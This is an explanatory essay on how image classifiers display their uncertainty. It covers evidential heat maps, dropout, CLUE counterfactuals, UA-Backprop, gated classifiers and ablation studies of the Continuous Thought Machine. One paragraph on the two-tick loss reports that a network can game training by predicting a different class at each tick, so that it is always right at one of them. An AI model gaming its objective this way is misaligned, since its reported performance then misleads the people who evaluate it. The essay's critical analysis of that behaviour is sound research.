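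The figures for a brain scan are inconsistent, because beliefs and vacuity should sum to 1. Beliefs of 0.49 and 0.36 leave at most 0.15 for vacuity, but the reported vacuity is 0.37.

### Testing the two maps

In one test, Jeong and colleagues rotated a handwritten 9 in steps from 0 to 180 degrees. Vacuity was high throughout, even at small angles where the network still gave the right answer, and dissonance peaked where the prediction was changing. The high vacuity is not surprising, because for the tests they had also trained the networks to be maximally uncertain about altered images, including randomly rotated ones.

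Their main test removed pixels in order of their score on a map, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest. Removing high-vacuity pixels first should have reduced uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the average effect was 0.40 in that order and 0.49 in the reverse order, and the researchers read both figures as increases in uncertainty. They count the difference as a success because removing low-vacuity pixels first raised uncertainty more. But those are mostly the pixels that support the predicted class, so the result largely repeats what the class heat map had already shown.

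The choice of images also limits the test. Jeong and colleagues used up to 200 correctly classified images per class, picking those with the highest belief. These images have the least uncertainty to explain. Only 5 MNIST digits and 33 brain scans had any dissonance. FullGrad, which the researchers recommend for its completeness, also gave weaker vacuity maps on average than integrated gradients or SHAP.

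They acknowledge that the method spreads a single result for the whole image over its parts. The maps therefore show uncertainty but don't explain it. For example, a dog's face on its own might produce a belief of 0.9 and its half-hidden body only 0.3, but the maps cannot show this. Measuring these values would require running the network on each region separately, which takes about 50 passes for 50 regions.

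Jeong and colleagues do not report whether vacuity or dissonance separates right from wrong answers better than confidence does. The maps do not help identify confident errors. If the network has a belief of 0.95 in the wrong class, the dissonance map is blank and the vacuity map is the reversed heat map of that class, just as they would be if that class were correct.

### Repeated passes with dropout

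Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, which reduces overfitting. If it stays on afterwards, repeated passes over the same image give different probabilities, and their spread is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose one pass gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. Their average is an even split, which has an entropy of 0.69 before scaling, while each pass has an entropy of 0.33. The difference, 0.37 when calculated from the unrounded values, is called mutual information and measures how much the predictions vary between passes. If both passes had given an even split, the average would be the same but the mutual information would be zero.

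Ruijs and colleagues ran 50 passes per image on their two Fashion-MNIST networks. Dropout cut GoogLeNet's calibration error from 2.82% to 1.37% but hardly changed that of the network derived from VGG-16 (5.66% to 5.61%). Both networks' wrong predictions generally had higher entropy than their correct ones, and the gap was wider for the VGG-16 network. GoogLeNet's predictions for shirts and coats were often uncertain even when they were correct.

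That comparison does not show that dropout is better than ordinary confidence at finding errors, because ordinary confidence also tends to be lower for wrong answers, and Ruijs and colleagues do not compare how well the two detect errors. The VGG-16 network also varied little from pass to pass, even on images that were probably ambiguous. A confident error that every pass repeats looks the same as a confident correct answer.

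The spread between passes can also be drawn as a map. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that makes a heat map in every pass and then computes the variance of each pixel's score across passes. If the scores in each heat map add up to the output, the variances of all pixels' scores and the covariances between pixels' scores add up to the variance of the prediction.

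The map can mislead because it shows only the variances and leaves out the covariances. Suppose an image has two pixels, with scores of 3 and 1 in one pass and 1 and 3 in the next. Each pixel has a variance of 1, so the map marks both. But the covariances cancel these variances exactly, so the total is 4 in both passes and the prediction does not change.

Schiller and colleagues evaluated such maps for a small convolutional network on MNIST, using eight measures of quality. The maps were almost identical when the researchers repeated them with new random numbers. They did worse when the researchers inverted the brightness of small patches, which should have made those patches a source of uncertainty. With all four heat map methods, the altered patches moved down the ranking on average. Either the maps or the test could be at fault, since inverting a patch may not make the network less certain.

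A second test blurred the highest-ranked pixels and measured the change in uncertainty. All four methods had nearly the same average score, but their scores on individual images were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Schiller and colleagues doubt that this test is reliable on MNIST, because blurring can create new uncertainty. On this evidence, a variance map shows how unstable the heat map is but does not reliably identify what made the network uncertain.

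### Images that would make the classifier more certain

A more direct approach is to look for a similar image that the classifier would be sure about. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, do this with a second network, a generative model that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Starting from the numbers that best reproduce the original image x₀, their method (CLUE) changes z to minimise

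uncertainty of the classifier about image(z) + distance between image(z) and x₀

The display highlights the pixels that differ between the result and the original. For one ambiguous digit, the method redrew the lower part. Changing the pixels directly would also lower the uncertainty, but it tends to produce meaningless noise, much as feature visualisation does without regularisers. The generative model restricts the search to images that look like digits.

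The classifier rates every candidate during the search, so the resulting image shows a change that would reduce the classifier's uncertainty. This explains the uncertainty only in a limited sense, because the image doesn't show how the layers produced it or whether other changes would also reduce it. *δ-CLUE* (2021) addresses the second problem by generating a varied set of counterfactuals for one image, since an ambiguous digit might become either a clear 2 or a clear 7. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends the idea to changes that move whole groups of uncertain inputs towards inputs the classifier is certain about.

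The generative model can distort the result. Antorán and colleagues found that when it was too small, merely encoding and redrawing an uncertain digit made the classifier much more certain. The highlighted pixels then included details that the generative model could not reproduce, whether or not those details had contributed to the classifier's uncertainty.

In the user study of CLUE, participants saw a case the model was uncertain about next to a similar one it was certain about, and predicted whether it would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain case, 62% when it was a random real one, and 53% when it came from a single step along the gradient. The difference is large, although each version of the study had only ten participants and the cases were tables of facts about law students and criminal defendants, not images. Participants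 predicted only whether the model would be certain, not whether it would be right.

A counterfactual may also lead to a wrong answer, because the search rewards certainty in any class. Antorán and colleagues made counterfactuals only for the roughly 20% of test cases with the highest uncertainty, and they recommend ordinary feature-importance methods for the rest. The uncertainty score, rather than the picture, therefore determines which predictions are treated as suspect, and confident errors get no counterfactual.

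### Dividing the uncertainty among the pixels

Comparing an image with its counterfactual gives a score for every pixel, but *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) reports that such scores do poorly on standard tests of heat maps. The paper proposes adding up the changes along a path from a reference image with no uncertainty, so that the pixel scores account for all the uncertainty.

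Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, reach the same total without a generative model. They train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions disagree, using the same mutual information as for dropout. Their method, UA-Backprop, then works backwards in three steps:

1. Divide the uncertainty among the classes, according to each class's probabilities in the different networks.
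2. Pass each class's share back to the logits, mostly to the logit of the same class.
3. Spread each logit's share over the pixels in proportion to a heat map for that logit, and add up the results.

Suppose the total is 0.37, as in the cat and dog example, and each logit receives half, or 0.185. A region that contains 60% of the cat map and 20% of the dog map gets 0.6 × 0.185 + 0.2 × 0.185, or about 0.15.

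The pixel scores add up to the total because the method rescales every heat map to add up to one. A random map rescaled this way would also match the total, so this property, called completeness, is not evidence that the scores are in the right places. The scores also cannot be negative, so the map cannot show a region that made the networks more certain.

The blurring test is better evidence. Wang and colleagues took highly uncertain images, blurred the highest-scoring pixels and measured how much of the uncertainty disappeared. These are the results for blurring up to 5% of the pixels:

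| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 85% | 85% | 30% | 76% |
| Plain gradient of the uncertainty | 74% | 80% | 28% | 71% |
| Integrated gradients with blurring | 52% | 97% | 32% | 90% |
| CLUE | 87% | 63% | 15% | 35% |

UA-Backprop had the best average over all the tests, including ones with at most 2% of pixels blurred, but it was not the best on any of the four datasets here. CLUE did well only on the simple digits. The test is somewhat unfair to CLUE because it blurs the pixels instead of giving them the values that CLUE proposes.

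The percentages probably overstate how well every method works, because they record the lowest uncertainty reached at any point during the blurring. The comparison also doesn't include randomly chosen pixels. Even so, blurring a twentieth of a picture often removed most of the networks' disagreement. This supports the claim that the marked pixels contribute to the uncertainty, which a display alone could not do. How the layers turn those pixels into disagreement remains unexplained.

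Lower uncertainty does not necessarily mean a better answer, since the networks might come to agree on the wrong class. Wang and colleagues still found the maps useful in training. Using them to weight the features of networks trained on small samples raised average accuracy from 48.8% to 51.4%, while maps from the plain gradient raised it to 49.7%.

They did not test whether the maps separate right from wrong predictions. If all the networks confidently agree on a wrong class, the mutual information is close to zero, so there is almost none to divide among the pixels.

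### Multiplying out the gates

All these methods add something to a classifier to picture its uncertainty. Aldroubi (2026), in *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions*, instead builds a classifier whose last step people can follow by hand. It replaces the softmax with a series of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The first class receives the share of the probability given by its gate, the second gate takes its share of what is left, and so on. The last class has no gate and receives the remainder. If qᵢ is the gate for class i, the class's probability is

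hᵢ = qᵢ × (1 − q₀) × (1 − q₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

For one uncertain picture of a 7, the network produced gates of 0.31 for class 2, 0.37 for class 3 and 1.00 for class 7. The other gates before class 7 were zero.

| Class | Probability left | Gate | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 × 0.31 = 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.69 × 0.37 = 0.26 |
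| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.69 × 0.63 = 0.43 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 × 1.00 = 0.43 |
| 8 and 9 | 0 | – | 0 |

The answer is 7, with a confidence of 0.43. The gate of 1.00 means that class 7 received all the confidence left over from classes 2 and 3, not that the prediction was certain.

The trace is exact for this final step because the network performs these same multiplications. Readers can also use it to predict the result of an ablation more precisely than any heat map allows. Setting the gate for class 2 to zero would change the probabilities to 0.37 for class 3 and 0.63 for class 7.

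The trace does not show why the gate for class 2 was 0.31. In the MNIST version, each gate comes from its own fully connected network with two hidden layers, which takes all 784 pixels as input. The gate value doesn't show whether, for example, a curved stroke made the 7 look like a 2. All the gates are computed from the same image, so they are not successive stages of thought, and their order matters only for the multiplication.

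The gates also contain no more information than the class probabilities. Anyone can calculate the gates from an ordinary softmax classifier's output by dividing each class's probability by the total for that class and all later ones. For class 3, this is 0.255 / 0.69, or 0.37. The trace can therefore show more than the confidence of 0.43 alone, such as which classes came second and third, but it cannot separate right from wrong answers better than the full list of probabilities can.

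A different order would change the gates even if the probabilities stayed the same. If the order were 7, 2, 3, the gates would be 0.43 for class 7, 0.55 for class 2 and 1.00 for class 3. Aldroubi trained the network with ten different orders and found accuracies between 97.3% and 97.6%, so the order has little effect on accuracy, though it greatly changes how the trace looks.

This matters most for confident errors. In another example, the network classified a 5 as a 6 with a confidence of 0.97, and the gate for class 5 was only 0.023. Aldroubi interprets this as a failure at a single gate. But if class 6 came before class 5, the same probabilities would give a gate of 0.97 for class 6 and roughly 0.8 for class 5, and the failure would seem to be at the gate for class 6. Without the correct label, there would be no sign of a failure, because a correctly classified 6 should also produce a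 low gate for class 5.

The gates also become harder to read as the number of classes grows. A version for CIFAR-100 has 20 components for each of the 100 classes, and therefore 1,999 gates. Its accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 71.8% for a softmax network of similar size.

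## The Continuous Thought Machine: fifty visible steps per image

The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), a classifier from Sakana AI, works through its steps one after another, unlike Aldroubi's gates, which look like a series of decisions but are all computed at once from the same image. *Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent network that processes one unchanging image for 50 ticks and gives a prediction at each. The trace consists of the network's own outputs, so it doesn't require a probe.

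Before the first tick, a ResNet-152 processes the photograph. Darlow and colleagues removed its final averaging and classification steps and shrank its first filters from 7×7 to 3×3 so that each feature would cover less of the image. The modified network turns a 224×224-pixel photograph into a 14×14 grid with a list of features at each position. It runs once, and its output stays fixed for all 50 ticks.

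The visible steps therefore begin after the convolutional backbone has turned pixels into features. An ordinary ResNet turns the same kind of features into logits with one average and one weighted sum. The ticks don't show how the backbone detects edges, fur or floppy ears.

### One tick, step by step

The recurrent module has 4,096 units, which the paper calls neurons. Each tick has five steps:

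1. **Query.** A weighted sum turns the synchronisation values of 2,048 pairs of units into a query, a list of numbers that determines which features the attention favours.
2. **Attention.** The module compares the query with the features at each of the 196 positions, turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax, and computes the weighted average of the features. Sixteen attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights.
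3. **Unit update.** A shared network combines the result with the units' current activations and gives every unit a new input. Each unit then has a small private network, which computes its next activation from its last 25 inputs.
4. **Synchronisation.** The module updates a running score for each chosen pair of units, based on how their activations have varied together.
5. **Class scores.** A weighted sum of the synchronisation values of 8,196 pairs gives the 1000 logits.

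Before the first tick, the activations and past inputs are constants learned in training, so the first query is the same for every photograph.

Published descriptions of the shared network in step 3 differ. Darlow and colleagues describe a deep network that narrows to 16 numbers and then widens again. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, which analyses the ImageNet version that Sakana AI released, describes a single layer.

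The synchronisation of units i and j after t ticks is

Sᵢⱼ = (1/√t) Σ zᵢ(τ) zⱼ(τ)

where z(τ) is a unit's activation at tick τ and the sum runs over all ticks so far. The full formula includes a learned decay that can give recent ticks more weight, but on ImageNet only 3 of the 8,196 pairs had any meaningful decay. Here are three units over four ticks:

| Unit | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Synchronisation with A |
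|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4/√4 = 2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4/√4 = 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0/√4 = 0 |

Two units whose activations stayed at 1 throughout would also score 2, so "synchronisation" here does not require a shared rhythm. The model uses about 0.1% of the 8.4 million possible pairs, chosen at random before training.

Darlow and colleagues first tried computing the predictions directly from the current activations, but these oscillated too much for stable behaviour. Synchronisation changes more slowly because it sums over past ticks.

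### A loss that uses two of the fifty ticks

Each tick produces its own class probabilities, and therefore its own certainty and its own cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for a correct class with probability p. For each training image, Darlow and colleagues average the losses at two ticks, the one with the lowest loss (t₁) and the one with the highest certainty (t₂):

L = (L(t₁) + L(t₂)) / 2

Suppose there are three ticks and three classes, and the photograph shows a cat:

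| Tick | Cat | Dog | Fox | Loss | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.44 |

Tick 2 has the lowest loss and tick 3 the highest certainty, so the overall loss is the average of the losses at these two ticks, (0.36 + 1.90)/2, or 1.13. The prediction at tick 1 does not count toward it. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of "cat" at ticks 2 and 3.

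Sensorimotor AI's *Continuous Thought Machines and how to think about thought* (2026), a summary of a talk by Darlow, reports that he spent a month refining this loss. A loss on the last tick alone can teach a network to answer only there. With the two-tick loss, the network can try out hypotheses at the other ticks without a penalty, which Darlow called "freedom of thought". This also makes the trace harder to interpret, because a wrong class at an unselected tick could be either a hypothesis on the way to the answer or a meaningless intermediate state that the loss did not penalize.

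A network could also lower this loss without recognising the image. Training uses the correct label to find the tick with the lowest loss, so a network with ten classes could predict a different class at each of ten ticks and always be right at one of them. Half of the loss would then be close to zero for any image. Darlow warned in the talk that CTMs can cheat on CIFAR-10 by assigning classes to individual ticks, which makes their behaviour there misleading. ImageNet has 20 times as many classes as the network has ticks, so this strategy would work much less well.

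*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* is only partly right to describe rising certainty as built into the training objective. A low loss requires a high probability for the correct class at both selected ticks, and a high probability usually means high certainty. Training therefore favours high certainty at some tick, but the loss doesn't depend on the order of the ticks. A network with high certainty at tick 1 and low certainty at the other 49 could have an equally low loss.

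Certainty must rise mostly because of the module's design. All photographs start from the same state, and information about the image enters only through attention. The synchronisation formula also contributes. If the average product of two units' activations stays the same, the sum grows in proportion to t, but the formula divides it only by √t. Every synchronisation value would then double between tick 10 and tick 40, as would the logits, apart from a constant. Since larger logits alone raise certainty, a rising curve is weak evidence that the network is working something out. Later ablations also suggest that growing logits are a major cause of the rise.

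### Accuracy and certainty over the ticks

The CTM's top prediction was correct for 72.47% of the ImageNet validation images, and its top five predictions included the correct class for 89.89%. A 34-layer ResNet had already reached 75.0% on the first measure in 2015 (He et al.), though its test images were prepared differently. Darlow and colleagues say they were not aiming for the best possible accuracy and expect more tuning to improve it. They give no ImageNet result for the same backbone with an ordinary final layer, so it is unclear how much the 50 ticks contribute to accuracy. On CIFAR-100, CTMs trained with different numbers of ticks had similar accuracies, with the highest at 50 ticks by a small margin.

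Darlow and colleagues compared four ways of getting an answer from the ticks so far, using top-five accuracy:

- take the current tick's prediction
- take the prediction from the most certain tick
- average the logits of all the ticks
- average the logits, weighted by certainty

The current tick's prediction is a sensible choice up to about tick 15. After that, it is better to consider certainty, for example by using the prediction from the most certain tick. A plain average of the predictions does worst. The researchers infer that the network improves its prediction over the ticks and may give wrong answers with low certainty along the way.

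The poor result for the plain average does support part of this. If the logits grew from tick to tick but kept their relative sizes, the average would have the same top classes as every tick. The ranking of the classes must therefore change between ticks. But the change is not always an improvement, since after tick 15 an earlier, more certain prediction is on average a better choice than the latest one. This qualifies the claim in Sakana AI's announcement, *Introducing Continuous Thought Machines*, that the CTM's answers become more accurate the longer it "thinks".

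Most images reach a certainty of 0.8 in fewer than ten ticks, but some take up to 50, and about 20% never reach it. All images reach 0.5, although the technical report is inconsistent about how soon, giving about 4 ticks in one place and fewer than 20 in another.

These thresholds are less strict than they sound, because the maximum entropy for 1000 classes is high (ln 1000, or 6.91). If a network divides its probability evenly among a few classes and gives the rest zero, its certainty is:

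| Classes sharing the probability | Confidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 31 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Passing the certainty threshold of 0.8 means that the network has narrowed the options down to a few classes, not necessarily that it has chosen one. A network that splits its probability evenly between three breeds of terrier would pass, while one that gives a single class a probability of 0.8 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 would fail, with a certainty of 0.73.

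Darlow and colleagues call this pattern native adaptive computation, because a user could stop the network once it is certain enough. The announcement makes the stronger claim that the CTM can "decide to spend less time thinking on simpler images". *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* points out that the network has no way to stop itself and always runs for the full 50 ticks. A user would have to add a stopping rule, as with early exits.

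### Calibration from averaged probabilities

The CTM's calibration plots look very good, and Darlow and colleagues attribute this to its gradual process. For each tick, they take the class the network predicts and average its probability over all ticks up to that point, rather than using its probability at that tick alone. They then compare these averages with how often the predictions are right.

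If the probability of the predicted class over five ticks is 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the network's confidence at tick 5 is 0.95, but the plot uses the average, 0.67. The difference can be much larger over 50 ticks. If the probability jumps from 0.10 to 0.95 at tick 2 for one photograph and at tick 40 for another, both end with a confidence of 0.95, but their averages are 0.93 and 0.29.

The averaged confidence therefore depends partly on how quickly the network becomes confident. If the averages are well calibrated, predictions that took longer to become confident should be wrong more often, much as Baldock and colleagues found for predictions that settle in late layers. Darlow and colleagues don't compare the averages with the network's confidence at its final or most certain tick, so it is unknown whether the averages predict errors any better.

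They also say that such calibration usually requires adjustments after training or a special training setup. But averaging over ticks itself adjusts the output, though it has no constant to fit. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* repeats the claim in a stronger form, describing the logits themselves as well calibrated. The plots do not establish that, and the researchers do not report an expected calibration error.

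On CIFAR-10, the CTM was better calibrated than both a network without recurrence and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. The comparison with the non-recurrent network is uneven, because that network makes only one prediction and has nothing to average. The LSTM is a fairer comparison because it also had 50 ticks and the same averaging. It was still underconfident, so averaging alone doesn't guarantee good calibration.

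In the same experiment, both the CTM and the LSTM were more uncertain on images that took people longer to classify, so this pattern is not specific to the CTM's design. Darlow's warning about CIFAR-10 is another reason to be cautious about all these results.

### Attention paths

Darlow and colleagues average the attention weights over the 16 heads and overlay them on the photograph to show where the CTM attends. Arrows trace the approximate centre of these weights from the first tick to the last, and a curve next to the picture shows the model's certainty. In their examples, the attention moves smoothly between regions. Sometimes it concentrates on a nose or an outline, and sometimes it spreads over a wide area or drifts in one direction, such as from bottom to top. In the announcement's example of a gorilla, it moves from the eyes to the nose to the mouth.

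The arrows simplify the weights a great deal. If half the heads attend to an animal's left eye and half to its right, the centre lies between the eyes, where no head is attending. Each position's features also depend on a much larger part of the photograph than the grid cell the overlay colours, so attention on the nose may retrieve information about the rest of the face.

Comparisons with human gaze need similar care, because the CTM doesn't get a sharper view of a new part of the scene, as people do when they move their eyes. The backbone has already computed the features at every position. In his 2026 talk, Darlow previewed a second version in which the network controls the position, zoom and rotation of several viewing windows, which would be closer to looking around.

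Certain and uncertain predictions differ most clearly in their certainty curves. The curve typically rises steeply in the first few ticks for a certain prediction, but stays low and rises only gradually for an uncertain one. Darlow and colleagues do not report a corresponding difference in the attention paths, such as longer paths for harder photographs.

The two photographs in the main display of their technical report are random picks from the validation set. One of them starts with low certainty and a wrong answer, and becomes correct only in later ticks. An appendix adds four more:

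| Final prediction | What the trace shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong | Low certainty |
| Correct | A plausible class in second place |
| Wrong | The correct class appears first and is then lost |
| Correct | Low certainty |

The first and last rows show that low certainty does not indicate whether the answer is right. Darlow and colleagues call the third case "over-thinking", the word Kaya and colleagues used for the same pattern in VGG-16. Kaya and colleagues counted how often it happened, but Darlow and colleagues give only this example. They describe none of the examples as a confident error, which would be the most useful test of whether the display can reveal a mistake.

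### The case for a sequential process

Darlow and colleagues conclude that the CTM retrieves information from different parts of an image in sequence. The announcement calls the attention patterns "a window into the model's reasoning process" that shows which features are most relevant to the network. Measurements over the validation set support some of the researchers' claims about the ticks, including when certainty rises and which tick gives the best answer. Their claims about attention on photographs rest on inspecting examples. No eye-tracking data supports the comparison with human attention, and the technical report includes no test of whether the features along a path affect the answer.

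The researchers say that the CTM did not move its attention around the image at first and learned to do so during training, although they do not show the data. Nothing in the loss rewards such movement, so they treat it as emergent. This is a reasonable description, but the movement could have several causes. The query depends on synchronisation, which changes at every tick, so the attention may shift even when the shift does not help classification.

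The timing also makes it hard to interpret a whole path as a search for the answer. The CTM makes a prediction at every tick, although Sakana AI's *ctm-imagenet*, the description that accompanies the released network, says that it learns to "look around" images before making predictions. Most images pass a certainty of 0.8 within the first ten ticks, so at least four fifths of the path for those images comes after that point. Later ablations also suggest that much of the path is the same from one photograph to the next.

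The path of a CTM's attention is much stronger evidence of a sequential process on mazes than on photographs, because a maze has a correct route to compare it with. The researchers trained a CTM to output up to 100 steps of the route through mazes of 39 by 39 cells, without giving it any labels for positions in the image. Its attention followed the route from the start. When they let it run for twice as many ticks as in training, its attention continued along the route beyond the 100 steps it had learned to output.

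Another task in the paper suggests that the order of attention can depend partly on chance. The network is given a row of 64 values, each 1 or −1, and must find the sign of the running product at every position. Two CTMs that differed only in their random seed both learned to do this perfectly, but one moved its attention from the start of the row to the end and the other from the end to the start. The ImageNet displays appear to come from a single trained network, so a second one might reach similar accuracy while its attention follows quite different paths.

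## The Continuous Thought Machine: testing what its visible steps do

The ImageNet displays show that the CTM's attention moves and its certainty rises, but not whether either affects the answer. In October 2026, Thomas Hannagan tested this by interfering with Sakana AI's released network, without training it further. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, his analysis, mostly uses 1,000 validation photographs, one from each class. Its main accuracy figures use the prediction from the tick with the highest certainty, which is right for 72.3% of the photographs.

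### Interfering with attention

Hannagan changed the attention step, in which a query selects features from the photograph, in four ways:

| Change | What the network receives at each tick | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Features selected by the photograph's own queries | 72.3% | 69.5–75.0% |
| Swapped queries | Features selected by another photograph's queries | 67.5% | 64.6–70.4% |
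| Frozen query | The same selection as at the first tick | 48.0% | 45.0–51.1% |
| Uniform attention | The plain average over all positions | 14.5% | 12.5–16.6% |
| No attention | Nothing about the photograph | 0.1% | 0–0.3% |

The last row is a check. The model starts from the same learned state for every photograph, so without attention it labels them all "football helmet", which is right for one in 1,000.

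Freezing the query reduces the number of correct answers by a third. This is the best evidence so far that the movement of attention on photographs is more than a by-product, and it supports Darlow and colleagues' claim that the CTM retrieves information in sequence.

The result for uniform attention is harder to interpret. A plain average of the features still contains a lot of information about the class, since an ordinary ResNet classifies photographs from such an average. The 14.5% is therefore probably due to the module never having received this kind of input in training. The same objection applies less strongly to the frozen query, because the network receives that selection at the first tick of every normal run. A CTM trained from the start with a fixed query would show how much of the accuracy requires movement, but Hannagan did not train one.

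Swapping the queries lowers accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points, which is 7% of the correct answers. The path matters, but one made for a different photograph works almost as well.

### One schedule for all photographs

These two results are compatible because a query is a list of numbers that favours certain features wherever they are in the picture, rather than directly specifying a position. Real queries can't be described so simply, but suppose that for every photograph the query favours face-like features at tick 1 and outlines at tick 2. If one photograph has a gorilla's face at the top left and another has a dog's face on the right, the attention starts in different places and follows different paths, although the queries are identical. Freezing the query at its tick 1 value would leave the network with only the faces, but swapping queries between the two photographs would change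 nothing.

Hannagan tested how far this holds by averaging the queries of many images at each tick. He then computed attention maps for 400 other images, using the average queries in place of their own. The cosine similarity between these maps and those made with the images' own queries was 0.936, where 1 means identical proportions.

Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated maps can have a fairly high cosine. The CTM's maps are about as concentrated as one that spreads its weight equally over 96 of the 196 positions, which would have a cosine of √(96/196), or 0.70, with a completely flat map. The average queries' cosine of 0.936 is far higher. But an image's own maps at successive ticks have a cosine of 0.948, so the remaining difference is about as large as the change from one tick to the next.

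Changes in the query are even more predictable. Adding the average change to an image's current query predicts its next attention map with a cosine similarity of 0.996. This method works only one tick ahead and requires the image's current query, so it does not give the whole path in advance.

A shared schedule weakens the most appealing interpretation of the displays, that the network chooses where to look next based on what it has just found. The path from a gorilla's eyes to its nose and mouth is not evidence of such a choice if the queries from a photograph of a teapot would lead to much the same path over the gorilla. Sakana AI's description of the attention patterns as a window into the model's reasoning therefore holds only in a weaker sense. The maps show which features the network retrieves at each tick, but not that it selected them because of the animal in the image.

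None of the ablations changes the order of the queries, so we don't know whether the model has to attend to the eyes before the mouth. Hannagan also did not remove the features at the highlighted positions to test whether the class score depends on them more than on other features.

In smaller CTMs, the query has almost no effect on accuracy. Hannagan ran the same ablations on two models with 128 units, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. Freezing or swapping the queries changed accuracy by at most 0.3%, and if anything raised it. Only flattening or removing attention reduced accuracy. Replacing the attention path drawn for either model would therefore barely affect its accuracy, even though the path would look like part of the model's reasoning. The small models also differ from the ImageNet one in their backbones and in how they pair units, so size may not be the only reason.

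### The class at the first tick

Hannagan trained linear probes to find out when the class becomes readable, using 50 photographs from each of 50 randomly chosen classes. He applied the probes to the averaged backbone features and to the network's state, the list of its 4,096 activations at one tick. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| What the prediction is based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
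| Probe on the averaged backbone features | 75% |
| Probe on the state at tick 1 | 79% |
| Probe on the state at its best, around ticks 4 to 6 | 86% |
| The CTM's own output at tick 1, limited to the 50 classes | 73% |
| The CTM's own output from tick 13 on, limited to the 50 classes | 92% |

The CTM's output was trained on all of ImageNet, whereas each probe had only about 40 photographs per class, so the probes are better compared with one another than with the output. Most of the information a probe can find in the state was already in the backbone's features before the visible steps began. The first tick adds about four points. Its query is the same for every photograph, so none of that gain can come from a search adapted to the image. Averaging discards differences between positions, so the 75% may understate how much information was already in the backbone's features.

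This seems to conflict with how often the CTM changes its answer. On 512 photographs and all 1000 classes, the share whose predicted class still differed from the final one was:

| Tick | 4 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different from the final class | 38% | 18% | 12% | 8% |

This is probably because the two measurements differ in difficulty. Fifty classes drawn at random from 1000 mostly look quite different from each other. The full set contains many close relatives, such as the breeds of terrier, and the network's prediction can switch between two breeds long after a probe could tell a terrier from a fire engine. The probe also reads the current state with its own weights, while the network's prediction comes from the synchronisation values, which need several ticks to build up. Early class information therefore doesn't mean that the network's prediction has settled early.

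On the 50 classes, the CTM's own output reached nine tenths of its final accuracy by tick 3 and levelled off at about tick 13. Sakana AI's claim that answers get more accurate with longer thinking holds until roughly then. After tick 16, the predicted class still changed for at least 12% of the photographs in the other sample, and Hannagan does not report how many of these predictions went from wrong to right. Late changes of class probably do little good on average, though they may look like corrections.

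### Why certainty rises

The average certainty rises from 0.48 to 0.95 over the 50 ticks, mostly within the first ten. The class scores come from the synchronisation values, which are running totals over all the ticks so far. These totals can raise certainty by making the scores favour one class more clearly or by making all the scores larger.

Hannagan separated the two by rescaling the 1000 class scores at every tick so that their overall size stayed constant. Certainty was then between 0.88 and 0.97 from the first tick on, and most of the rise disappeared. The result depends somewhat on the size he chose, because very large scores make almost any prediction look certain and could hide a real improvement. But it shows that the relative scores at tick 1 are already lopsided enough for high certainty, and that the scores are just too small overall to produce it.

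Another test froze the state partway through while the memory kept adding to its total:

| State frozen after | Certainty at tick 50 | Accuracy at tick 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.95 | 73% |
| Tick 4 | 0.98 | 28% |
| Tick 10 or 20 | Roughly as when frozen | 2–3% |

After tick 4, nothing new about the photograph reaches the memory in this run. Each tick adds the same products again. The contribution of this one state therefore grows by a factor of about √(50/4), or 3.5, between ticks 4 and 50. Whichever class that state favours pulls further ahead, right or wrong. (This follows from the square root in Darlow and colleagues' formula. Hannagan's formula divides by the number of ticks itself, which would keep the size constant and fits the experiment less well.)

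Adding up evidence is a sensible way to reach a decision if each addition is new. The frozen run shows that the CTM's certainty can also rise when the same evidence is repeated. In a normal run, the states change and the answers improve over the first few ticks, so some of the additions are informative, but the certainty curve alone doesn't show how much of the rise comes from them. Hannagan describes the rise in certainty as a growing gain, like a volume control being slowly turned up.

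The cause of the fall in accuracy is less obvious. Hannagan concludes that the CTM's answer depends on the variety of states along the way and not on any single one. That fits the design, but the network was never trained with a memory full of copies of one state, which may account for part of the fall. He also doesn't explain why freezing the state later lowers accuracy more. Perhaps later states produce larger products, which outweigh the earlier ones.

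In a third test, the memory received the normal states in random order. Certainty at intermediate ticks changed, but the final accuracy was 72% either way, as expected, since a sum does not depend on order. Part of a certainty curve's shape therefore comes only from the order in which the states are added. The network still computed the states in their usual order, so the test does not show whether that order matters for producing them.

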